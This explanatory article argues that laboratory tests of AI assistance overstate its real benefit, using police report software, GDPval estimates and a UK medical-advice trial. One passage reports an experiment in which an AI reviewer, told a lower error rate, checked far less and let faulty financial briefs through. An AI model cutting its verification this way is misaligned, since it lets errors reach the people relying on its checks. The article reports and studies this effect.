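# AI assistance in ideal-condition tests and in real use: why laboratory results may overstate the benefit

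## What a test of AI assistance measures

AI assistance is help from an AI system with a task a person is doing, such as when a doctor asks a chatbot about a case, a programmer accepts suggested code, or a police officer edits a machine-written draft. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this, and on average people do better with the help than without it. Many of those experiments used ideal conditions, meaning that researchers removed work, errors or choices that an ordinary user would face. Under field conditions (real tasks, ordinary users, normal time pressure, the tool as deployed), the benefit can shrink, and sometimes researchers find no benefit.

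Both kinds of figure exist for Draft One, a report-writing assistant for police made by Axon, the largest American supplier of body cameras. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, takes a few details from the officer, such as the type of incident, and uses a language model to write the narrative. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes a sergeant in Oklahoma City who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search with a police dog. Draft One produced a draft in eight seconds. A sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, quoted in Police Magazine at the product's launch, said it cut writing time by 82%.

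In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the product with patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Forty-two officers used it and 43 wrote reports as usual. Across 755 reports, the researchers found no statistically significant time saving. Manchester's reports had previously taken 54.6 minutes on average, so an 82% cut would have saved about 45 minutes per report.

These figures may all be true. The software takes eight seconds to turn a recording into text, and the sergeant usually takes 30 to 45 minutes to write a whole report. Subtracting one from the other gives a saving that nobody has observed, because the eight seconds leave out reading and fixing the draft. Adams suspected that the 82% came from officers' own impressions, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, gives the Fort Collins averages as eight minutes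 with the tool and 23 without, a cut of 65%. The Manchester times were measured from when an officer opened a new report to when the officer sent it for review, so they included the separate entries for every witness and piece of property, which Draft One doesn't write.

Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who co-wrote the study, thinks that checking the drafts and entering data took up whatever time the drafting saved. Many officers also already write routine reports from templates, which leaves less writing for the software to save. The officers still felt faster. Axon told Proof News that its numbers reflect many agencies, and that Draft One saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes a report.

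### Three quantities

A claim that AI "helps" with a task may refer to any of three quantities.

One kind of test, usually called a benchmark, measures the model alone. Researchers give the model a fixed set of problems and grade its answers, with no user involved. To benchmark Draft One, they would give it a hundred recordings and grade the drafts it produced.

A test can also measure how well, or how fast, an officer does the job with the model. This score depends on both the model and what the officer asks for, notices and accepts.

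What a police department presumably wants is a change in the final outcome at work, such as more hours on patrol or cases that hold up in court. Even the Manchester trial got only part of the way there. Adams and colleagues point out that supervisors might send back fewer AI-assisted reports, which would save the department time that their clock missed. A later study gives some reason to doubt it. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation critical of the product, describes how 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing which 20 came from Draft One. They saw no reliable gain in overall quality, and they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. (Accuracy was one of five ratings, and with five chances a single bad result is easier to get by luck.)

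For a person with a model there is a further choice, which is what to compare the pair with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use two baselines. Augmentation is the gain of a person with AI over the same kind of person without it. Synergy is the gain of a person with AI over whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. With H for the person's score, A for the AI's and HA for the pair's:

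augmentation = HA − H

synergy = HA − max(H, A)

One experiment illustrates the difference. It used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

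On the hotel reviews, AI assistance made people much more accurate, but the AI was more accurate still on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it. Augmentation, the improvement over people working alone, is still the right measure where law or safety rules out leaving the task to the AI. This applies to police reports because an officer has to vouch for the text under oath.

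### Efficacy, effectiveness and two kinds of trial

Medicine has long distinguished between a treatment's efficacy, which is its effect under favourable, controlled conditions, and its effectiveness, which is its effect in ordinary use. *Making trials matter*, a paper on the design of medical trials, describes this as the difference between whether a treatment can work and whether it does work in normal practice. A drug may do well in a hospital where staff control every dose, and less well among patients with several illnesses and only the usual supervision. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* also separates the two by who is counted, linking efficacy to the people who actually receive a treatment and effectiveness to everyone who is offered it. For software, efficacy would then be the effect on staff who use the tool, and effectiveness the effect on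 all staff who have access to it. If a tool saves its users ten minutes a day but half the staff ignore it, the average saving across all staff is five minutes a day. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting both effects.

*Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) introduced the distinction between explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment works in the way its designers think, and pragmatic trials, which help people choose between treatments. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, a history of the idea, retells the paper's example of a trial comparing radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug that makes the tumour more sensitive to it. If the aim is to learn whether the drug sensitises tumours, both groups should get radiotherapy on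 day 31, so that only the drug differs. If the aim is to decide how to treat patients, the radiotherapy-only group should start on day one, because in practice doctors would have no reason to delay their treatment. Both designs are sound, but they can favour different treatments.

When researchers give both groups in an experiment the same tidy description of a problem, they isolate what the AI model adds once the description exists. They leave out the work of writing it, which may be greater for people who have to explain everything to a machine. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) makes a related distinction for medical AI, between the information that a device's result provides about treatment and the effect on patients when doctors act on it. Few trials are purely explanatory (run under ideal conditions) or purely pragmatic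 (run in ordinary use). The Manchester trial was mostly pragmatic, with real calls and the department's own records system, but it included only officers who were willing to join.

### The ideal conditions

Six conditions recur in tests of AI assistance, and a single test may combine several.

- Curated input: someone has made the problem description complete and clear before the model sees it. Example: a quiet recording on which the officer narrates the scene for the camera.
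- Curated output: someone has selected or edited the AI's output before the people in the study see it. Example: a vendor shows prosecutors its 20 cleanest drafts out of 100.
- Expert selection: a skilled person keeps the useful suggestions and throws away the rest. Example: a veteran sergeant picks the best of five drafts, and the software gets the credit.
- Uncounted prompting and checking: the clock skips the time spent describing the task, waiting and rewording, or the time spent reading, verifying and repairing the result. Example: the eight seconds in Oklahoma City.
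- Short, self-contained tasks: the test covers a piece of work that someone has cut loose from the rest of the job. Example: timing the narrative and leaving out the data entry.
- Motivated or trained users: the participants want the tool to work, or have had coaching. Example: a pilot that recruits only officers who asked to try the software.

In the field, the user sometimes does the curation. Murphy and O'Brien report that some officers with Draft One have begun describing events aloud so that the microphone picks them up, and the Manchester training taught officers to do so. Police in Fort Collins found that the software worked poorly in the noise of the downtown bars, which narrating is unlikely to fix. Users also still have to check the output. Anchorage's police gave up Draft One after a three-month trial. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the deputy chief explained that reviewing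 the drafts cut into the time saved by generating them.

Restrictions on how a tool is used can also reduce its measured benefit. Oklahoma City allowed Draft One only for minor incidents without an arrest, which probably made the drafts easier to check but also left less writing time to save.

### Reading the statistics

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the tool. The people who don't get it are the control group, and their results show what would have happened without it. During the Manchester trial, every shift got a new commander, and a shooting that involved an officer tied up much of the department in the last week. Either event could have slowed report writing and distorted a before-and-after comparison. The randomised comparison avoided this problem because both groups worked through both events. Randomising also helps keep the keenest officers from ending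 up mostly in one group.

Chance still leaves some difference between the groups, and a confidence interval indicates how much. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. Researchers usually calculate it by extending about two standard errors (a measure of the estimate's imprecision) on each side of the estimate. If the interval includes zero, they call the result "not significant", which doesn't mean they have shown that there is no effect.

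In the Manchester trial, Adams and colleagues' main estimate was a saving of 29.7 minutes per report, with a standard error of 39.6. The interval runs from roughly 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost, so taken alone it can't exclude the 82% saving Axon advertised. The estimate was imprecise because report times varied far more than expected. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 47 minutes, but it was more than 500, presumably because a few reports sat open for days. A second analysis compared times on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of a few very large values. The AI group was about 2% faster in that analysis, with an interval from about 20% faster to 20% slower. This rules out a saving close to the advertised one, at least in that department, but not a saving of several minutes.

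Hedges' g is a way of putting studies with different yardsticks on one scale. It is the difference between two group averages, in units of the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction:

g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), where N is the number of people in both groups together

Small samples exaggerate the raw ratio, so researchers multiply it by a correction factor, J, which is about 0.96 with ten people in each group and close to 1 with hundreds. For outcomes such as time, where less is better, they reverse the sign so that a positive g still means better performance with assistance. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 puts the average assisted person at about the 69th percentile of the unassisted group.

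Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use this scale to pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They estimate augmentation at 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy at −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so most of them can't be used to estimate synergy. The results also vary far more than chance would produce, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

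Comparing g between laboratories and workplaces can mislead, because g depends on how much task times vary as well as on how much time the tool saves. A saving of ten minutes, against the 47-minute spread in Manchester's past reports, gives a g of about 0.2. If everyone wrote up the same short incident and the spread fell to 15 minutes, the same saving would give a g of nearly 0.7, though the tool would be no better.

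### Who relies on the estimates

The difference between test results and real use matters to buyers, among others. The city council of Rialto, California, voted unanimously for a nine-year, $14.3 million package of police technology that included AI-written reports. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports a benchmark score of 89% and tickets closed 32% faster, but the company can't learn from either number what will happen to its junior engineers' skills or its security team's workload.

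Regulators also need these estimates. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) describe the testing and accuracy duties the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems, along with voluntary American guidance. They argue that evidence should be required to cover the people and workflows in the institution that will use the system. For dangerous uses, unlike beneficial ones, understating the help is a worse mistake than overstating it, which leads to needless caution. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

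The difference between test results and real use also matters for forecasts of AI-driven research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about whether they expected AI to automate their own field, and along what path. A forecast based on today's speed-up will get the dates wrong if that speed-up holds only for short, well-specified tasks. AI developers also use models to help people find faults in other models' work. A reviewer with an assistant may do very well in a test with no time limit, where each short answer contains one planted error, but the actual job may be to check a week of an AI agent's work when nobody knows whether it contains an error.

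## How ideal conditions change the estimate, worked with numbers

The calculations in this section use one example, with invented numbers, to show how much an ideal condition can add to an estimate of AI's benefit. Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report unaided. With AI, the analyst spends 6 minutes describing the task, waits 2 minutes for a draft and spends 10 minutes checking it. The draft has a 60% chance of being usable. If it isn't, the analyst throws it away and writes the report from scratch.

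### The expected time with AI

With p for the chance that the output is usable:

expected time with AI = prompting + waiting + checking + (1 − p) × unaided time

For the analyst, the average time per report is 6 + 2 + 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 minutes, a saving of 30%. Six in ten reports take 18 minutes and the other four take 78, because after a failure the analyst has spent 18 minutes on the attempt and still has the whole 60-minute job to do. Someone who judged the tool by a typical report would put the saving at 70%.

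The formula also gives a break-even rule. AI saves time only if

prompting + waiting + checking < p × unaided time

The left side is the time spent on every attempt (18 minutes here), and the right side is the average amount of unaided work an attempt replaces (36 minutes). Dividing the attempt time by the unaided time gives the lowest p at which the tool is worth trying, 18/60 or 30%. If the report took only 20 minutes unaided and each attempt still took 18 minutes, the AI would have to succeed more than 90% of the time.

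An ideal test removes some of these terms. The AI is equally good in every row of this table:

| What the test counts | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42 min | 30% |
| Everything except prompting (curated input) | 36 min | 40% |
| Only the usable drafts (curated output) | 18 min | 70% |
| Only the usable drafts, and 5 minutes of reading | 5 min | 92% |

Curated input probably increases the saving by more than the second row shows, because a clearer description should also make a usable draft more likely. If it raised p from 60% to 80%, the time would fall to 24 minutes and the saving would double to 60%.

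The formula assumes that a failure means starting again, which is often too pessimistic. If the analyst could repair a bad draft in 20 minutes, the expected time would be 26 minutes and the saving 57%. The formula also assumes that checking catches every failure, which is too optimistic.

Using averages can also overstate the saving if the AI fails more often on longer reports. Suppose half the reports take 30 minutes and the AI succeeds on 80% of them, while the other half take 90 minutes and it succeeds on 40%. The average report still takes 60 minutes and the average p is still 60%, but the expected time rises to 48 minutes and the saving drops to 20%.

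### When checking misses faults

An analyst who misses a fault doesn't redo the report, so on the clock a missed fault looks like a success. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search with diminishing returns. If a fault is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

chance of finding the fault = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at 5 minutes, the analyst's results depend on the checking time as follows:

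| Checking time | Average total time | Saving on the clock | Reports sent out with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 min | 87% | 40% |
| 5 min | 28 min | 53% | 15% |
| 10 min | 39 min | 35% | 5% |
| 20 min | 52 min | 14% | 0.7% |

A study that measured only time would rank these analysts in the wrong order if faults took a long time to fix. Lijo proposes also reporting the break-even defect cost, which is how long someone downstream would have to spend fixing each missed fault to cancel out the time the AI saves. It equals the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks with a fault. For 10 minutes of checking, and assuming that the analyst's unaided reports have no faults, it is 21 minutes divided by 0.054, or about six and a half hours.

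The person who checks the work may not bear the loss if it fails. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this by letting a worker and an employer put different weights on the cost of the work and the loss from a failure. Misplaced trust can also reduce checking. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs in which 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it checked far less, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. The test used a single AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people, but it shows how a reviewer can get faster by checking less.

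### Choosing among several outputs

A tester can also ask the AI for many outputs and have an expert pick one. Suppose that the report is a harder one, and each draft has only a 20% chance of being usable. One attempt would now be a waste of time, with an expected total of 66 minutes. With ten independent drafts, the chance that at least one is usable is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

A perfect selector would therefore find a usable draft 89% of the time. If the test ignores reading time, the expected total is 8 minutes for prompting and waiting plus an average of 6 minutes for fallbacks, an apparent saving of 76%.

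Reading all ten drafts at 10 minutes each would take 100 minutes, longer than writing the report. Stopping at the first usable draft would mean reading 4.5 drafts on average, for a total of 59 minutes. An expert who never misjudges a draft, and who finds a usable one 89% of the time, therefore saves the analyst one minute.

Ordinary users make mistakes when choosing drafts. For example, a user might accept 80% of usable drafts and 20% of unusable ones. On the hard report, where 20 of 100 drafts are usable, this user accepts 16 of the usable drafts and 16 of the 80 unusable ones. Half of the accepted drafts are unusable, even though the user judges 80% of drafts correctly. On the easier report, where 60% of drafts are usable, about 86% of the drafts the same user accepts would be usable. A second, fully independent check would raise the usable share of accepted drafts on the hard report from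 50% to 80%, but someone who rereads a draft is likely to miss the same fault twice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) allows for this by modelling the correlation between repeated checks.

The 89% also depends on the drafts failing independently. If the AI has a 40% chance of producing a usable draft on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is still 20%, but ten drafts include a usable one only about half of the time. On the tasks the AI can't do, every draft the selector accepts is wrong.

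Experiments on AI models show the same problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that when researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the chance that at least one was correct eventually passed 95%. The accuracy of automatic selection methods, such as taking the most common answer, stopped improving before 100 samples and stayed well below 95%. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), software tests selected the answers but sometimes passed faulty code. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where code that passed was more likely to be faulty. When the researchers penalized faulty code, extra attempts soon began to make the overall result worse.

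Generating more candidates doesn't help anyone tell which is good. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point formally and argues that reliable selection needs a further signal, such as running the code or checking a proof. Where such a signal is quick to get, selection can save a lot of time. If the analyst needed only 3 minutes to judge each draft, the perfect selector's total would fall from 59 minutes to 28. But a novice with the same ten drafts won't do as well.

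### OpenAI's estimates for GDPval

The best-known published version of this accounting comes from OpenAI, whose GDPval benchmark consists of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the AI's deliverables with human ones without being told which was which. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It added that these figures covered only the models' running time and fees, not human oversight, iteration and integration.

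Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put some of that work back. They use H for the expert's time without AI, M for the model's running time, R for the time an expert needs to review the output, and w for the model's win rate, meaning how often graders preferred its deliverable to the human one. If the expert tries the model once and does the task alone when the result isn't good enough:

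expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

If the expert tries up to n times before giving up:

expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

As n grows, the second formula approaches (M + R) / w. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes (M) and had a win rate (w) of 39%. With one attempt, the average time per task is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert works 1.12 times as fast and saves 11% of the time.

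| Model | Win rate | Speed, no review | Speed, one attempt | Speed, repeated attempts | Cost, no review | Cost, one attempt | Cost, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

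(Figures above 1 mean that the expert works faster, or more cheaply, with the model.)

The models rank in opposite orders by speed with and without review. GPT-4o produces a deliverable fastest, but an expert who used it would lose time. Under the break-even rule, reviewing an output takes about 27% of the time the expert would need to do the task, so trying a model with a win rate below that loses time, and each retry loses more. o4-mini's win rate is 29.1%, just above the threshold, so its benefit is very small.

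Patwardhan and colleagues list several limits of their calculation. The experts reported their own completion times, although other professionals checked them. The calculation omits the time employers often spend reviewing human work and ignores the chance that the human deliverable is poor. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic. They also note that the repeated-attempts formula understates the models' benefit, because a real user would improve the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

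Other choices affect the estimates as much. The formulas leave out prompting. The task writers had already supplied the full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts. The review time comes from graders who were comparing deliverables, so someone checking a single draft might be quicker. The published ratios also match those calculated from overall averages, but the models won more often on short tasks than on long ones. Allowing for that would probably lower the estimates, as with the analyst's reports.

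The largest question is what the expert does with a draft that loses the comparison. In the formula, the expert redoes all of it, but graders most often described GPT-5's losing deliverables as "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that share of the losing drafts, one attempt would make the work about 2.2 times as fast. Lijo treats the repair time as unknown and gets a range from 1.12 times as fast, if every losing draft needs a full redo, to 3.56 times, if repairs take no time. Even a flawless model couldn't exceed the upper figure without faster review or generation. The calculation also assumes that the expert catches every fault.

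Patwardhan and colleagues kept the same formulas and ratios in a later version of the paper, but the models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT‑5.2 beat or tied the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, clearly won 49.8%, and worked more than 11 times as fast. If the 404 and 109 minutes still applied, and each deliverable took 37 minutes to generate, trying the model once would make an expert about 1.5 times as fast, or 1.2 times if ties counted as failures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons, which on the same assumptions would make an expert a little under twice as fast. These updates are rough because the paper's own win rate is supposed to exclude ties, and experts may need more or less time to check a newer model's drafts.

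The exercise has become harder to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on a variant called GDPval-AA v2 as Elo scores, which rank the models against each other using a rating system from chess. The announcement gives no win rate against human professionals and no review time, so the formula can't be applied to its results. However, OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises business customers to add up all the costs of a task, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, and divide the total by the number of successful results. By that method, the analyst with a 60% success rate, who spends 18 minutes per attempt, needs 30 minutes per usable draft.

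### From one task to the working week

Benchmark tasks are pieces of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that GDPval and similar tests use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks, so that even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work. Estimating the saving across a job takes two more numbers:

saving in total hours = share of time AI suits × share of that time in which people use it × saving when they use it

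Suppose that AI suits a quarter of the analyst's 40-hour week, or ten hours, and the analyst uses it for five of them. A 30% saving on those five hours is an hour and a half, or about 4% of the week. The 92% saving from the ideal test would be 4.6 hours, or 11.5% of the week. A real change of 4% could easily go unnoticed in payroll data, such as the Danish records that economists have searched for effects of chatbots.

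Doubling the use of the tool wouldn't necessarily double the saving, because people presumably start with the tasks on which AI helps most. If the success rate on the analyst's other suitable tasks were 35%, AI would save 5% of the time those tasks take. Using it for all ten hours would then raise the weekly saving from 3.75% to about 4.4%.

The general rule here is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast:

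overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time writing the code that describes a circuit, a tool that writes it 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast. An infinitely fast tool would make the job 1.25 times as fast. This limit applies to the code-writing tool, not to AI in general, because a tool that also sped up testing and debugging would affect more of the work.

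A job can also take fewer hours of work without being finished any sooner. If a draft was always ready before the weekly review meeting, writing it faster won't bring the decision forward. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how the bottleneck can move from writing to review. People can produce drafts with little effort, but the same few reviewers have to check them all, and any faults they miss have to be fixed later. If the analyst's manager already spends all of her time approving reports, faster writing lengthens her queue without increasing the number of reports the department finishes.

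### Benefits that the formula leaves out

Most of the omissions discussed so far make AI look better than it is. Others make it look worse, so even a study that counts every minute of prompting and checking can understate the benefit.

Measuring only time saved misses cases where AI improves the work without making it faster. Lijo cites an experiment in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. The baseline can also understate how long work takes without AI, as it does in GDPval. If a colleague must spend 10 minutes reviewing each report the analyst writes unaided, the time without AI rises from 60 to 70 minutes. The expected time with AI also rises, from 42 to 46 minutes, because some reports are still written without it, but the saving grows from 30% to 34%.

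Waiting for an AI takes up a person's time only if they do nothing else useful meanwhile. This mattered little when chatbots answered in seconds, but AI agents may work on a task for much longer. Suppose an agent takes 45 minutes over the analyst's report, with everything else unchanged. The formula gives 85 minutes, far longer than working unaided. If the analyst does other useful work in the meantime, the report takes only 40 minutes of the analyst's time, plus any time lost switching between tasks. Both figures are correct, but the 40 minutes matters more when the department is short of staff, and the 85 when it has a deadline to meet.

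AI also leads people to take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an optional analysis would take 60 minutes unaided but is worth 40 minutes of the analyst's time, so without AI the analyst skips it. With AI, an attempt takes 18 minutes and has a 60% chance of producing something worth 40 minutes, and if it fails the analyst can drop the idea. The average gain is 0.6 × 40 − 18, or 6 minutes' worth of value. A time log would show 18 extra minutes of work. A survey based on estimates of how long the task would have taken by hand might record a saving of 42 minutes, which is just as wrong because the analyst would never have spent the hour.

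Finally, people get better at using AI with practice, but a trial that lasts an afternoon measures beginners unless the researchers recruit experienced users. Over time, the analyst might cut prompting to 4 minutes and checking to 7, and raise the success rate to 70% by choosing better tasks. The expected time would fall from 42 minutes to 31, and the saving would rise from 30% to 48%, with no change to the AI. The gain would be real only if the shorter checks still caught the faults, because an analyst who had merely come to trust the drafts would show the same reduction in time.

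## Tests of the model alone on fully specified tasks

The analyst in the worked example could describe the report in six minutes, but many people who turn to an AI system can't describe their problem well, because knowing which details matter is part of the expertise they lack. Benchmarks rarely test whether users can supply those details, since someone has usually put the relevant facts into the question. Most benchmarks therefore use curated input. Some of the clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from medicine, where one group of researchers gave the same cases to AI models directly and to members of the public who had the models' help.

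### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions.

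The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could chat with it for as long as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios 600 times, with no user involved.

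On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (interval 1.45 to 2.13) and did so in a little under half of their answers. They also named more of the "red flag" conditions, the serious ones that nobody should miss. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People did so about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those with and without a model.

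Augmentation was therefore negative for conditions and close to zero for the level of care. Because the control group could search the web, the trial doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than no help. Participants who used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI models to friends or family for medical questions.

### Where the answers were lost

| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition came up in the conversation | Right level of care, model alone |
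|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, so roughly 26 percentage points of the loss occurred during the conversation and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, but each conversation figure is uncertain by about six points, so this reversal could be due to chance.

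To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One response focused on "Saudi Arabia", a side detail in the user's message. Two users with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions, but it told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Both had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one had mentioned that the pain came on suddenly.

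The second loss came from choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random would have scored about 34%, so participants were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct suggestions. A doctor reading the same conversations would presumably have picked better, so a test with expert selection wouldn't have revealed this problem.

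Part of the fall from 94.9% for chatbots alone to 34.5% for people using them may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and a chatbot asked to name every relevant condition will probably list more than the participants' average of 1.33. The level-of-care question doesn't have this flaw, because everyone had to pick one of five options. The fall there was much smaller, from 56% to 43%, but people with AI still did no better than people with a search engine.

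### Why exam questions and simulated patients didn't predict this

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have revealed the same problem. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. For every combination of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. An exam question already includes the information a knowledgeable candidate needs to answer it. No user has to decide which symptoms to mention or interpret the reply, so information can't be lost at either step.

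Simulated users were a poor guide to how real people perform, even though they hold a conversation with the model. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient who used everyday language and had no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing the level of care, and didn't predict which they would find hard when naming conditions.

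The experiment doesn't establish why, but a likely reason is that a model told to have no medical knowledge can still use learned associations between symptoms. A model playing the patient also reads the whole scenario carefully every time, which people don't always do.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, found a similar mismatch outside medicine. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and paid participants to answer them with the help of either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, its scores differed from those of people using it by 21 points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer in its own words. Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark run, with the user entering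 the question almost word for word, the model answering it and the user submitting that answer.

The researchers also looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that a participant using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36%, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Often the user had asked a related but vaguer question, for instance leaving out a number that a maths problem depended on. Most of these errors therefore arose before the model replied, whereas in the medical trial the larger loss of accuracy came afterwards. The difference may be due to the format, since a correct reply is easy to recognise when it matches one of four printed options.

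The participants benefited from the help. With AI, the group that had first tried each question alone corrected 54% of its wrong answers and changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. But the choice of model mattered less than it did on the benchmark. GPT-4o beat the small model by 25 points when each worked alone, and by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. Vague questions reduced the stronger model's lead, and users caught some of the weaker model's mistakes. A company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one could overpay if it looked only at the benchmark.

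Chang and colleagues also tried to improve the simulated user. Like the simulated patients, it made too few mistakes at first. After they trained it on real conversations, the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o, and by slightly more for the small model. This improvement is useful, but it requires first collecting thousands of conversations with people.

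### Old models and acted patients

The medical trial can be criticized for using models that are now obsolete. Participants chatted with them between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. They also point out that a better model could raise the benchmark scores without raising the users' scores. Both losses look fixable in principle, since a model could ask for the missing symptoms and state its main conclusion more clearly, but whether newer models do this has to be tested.

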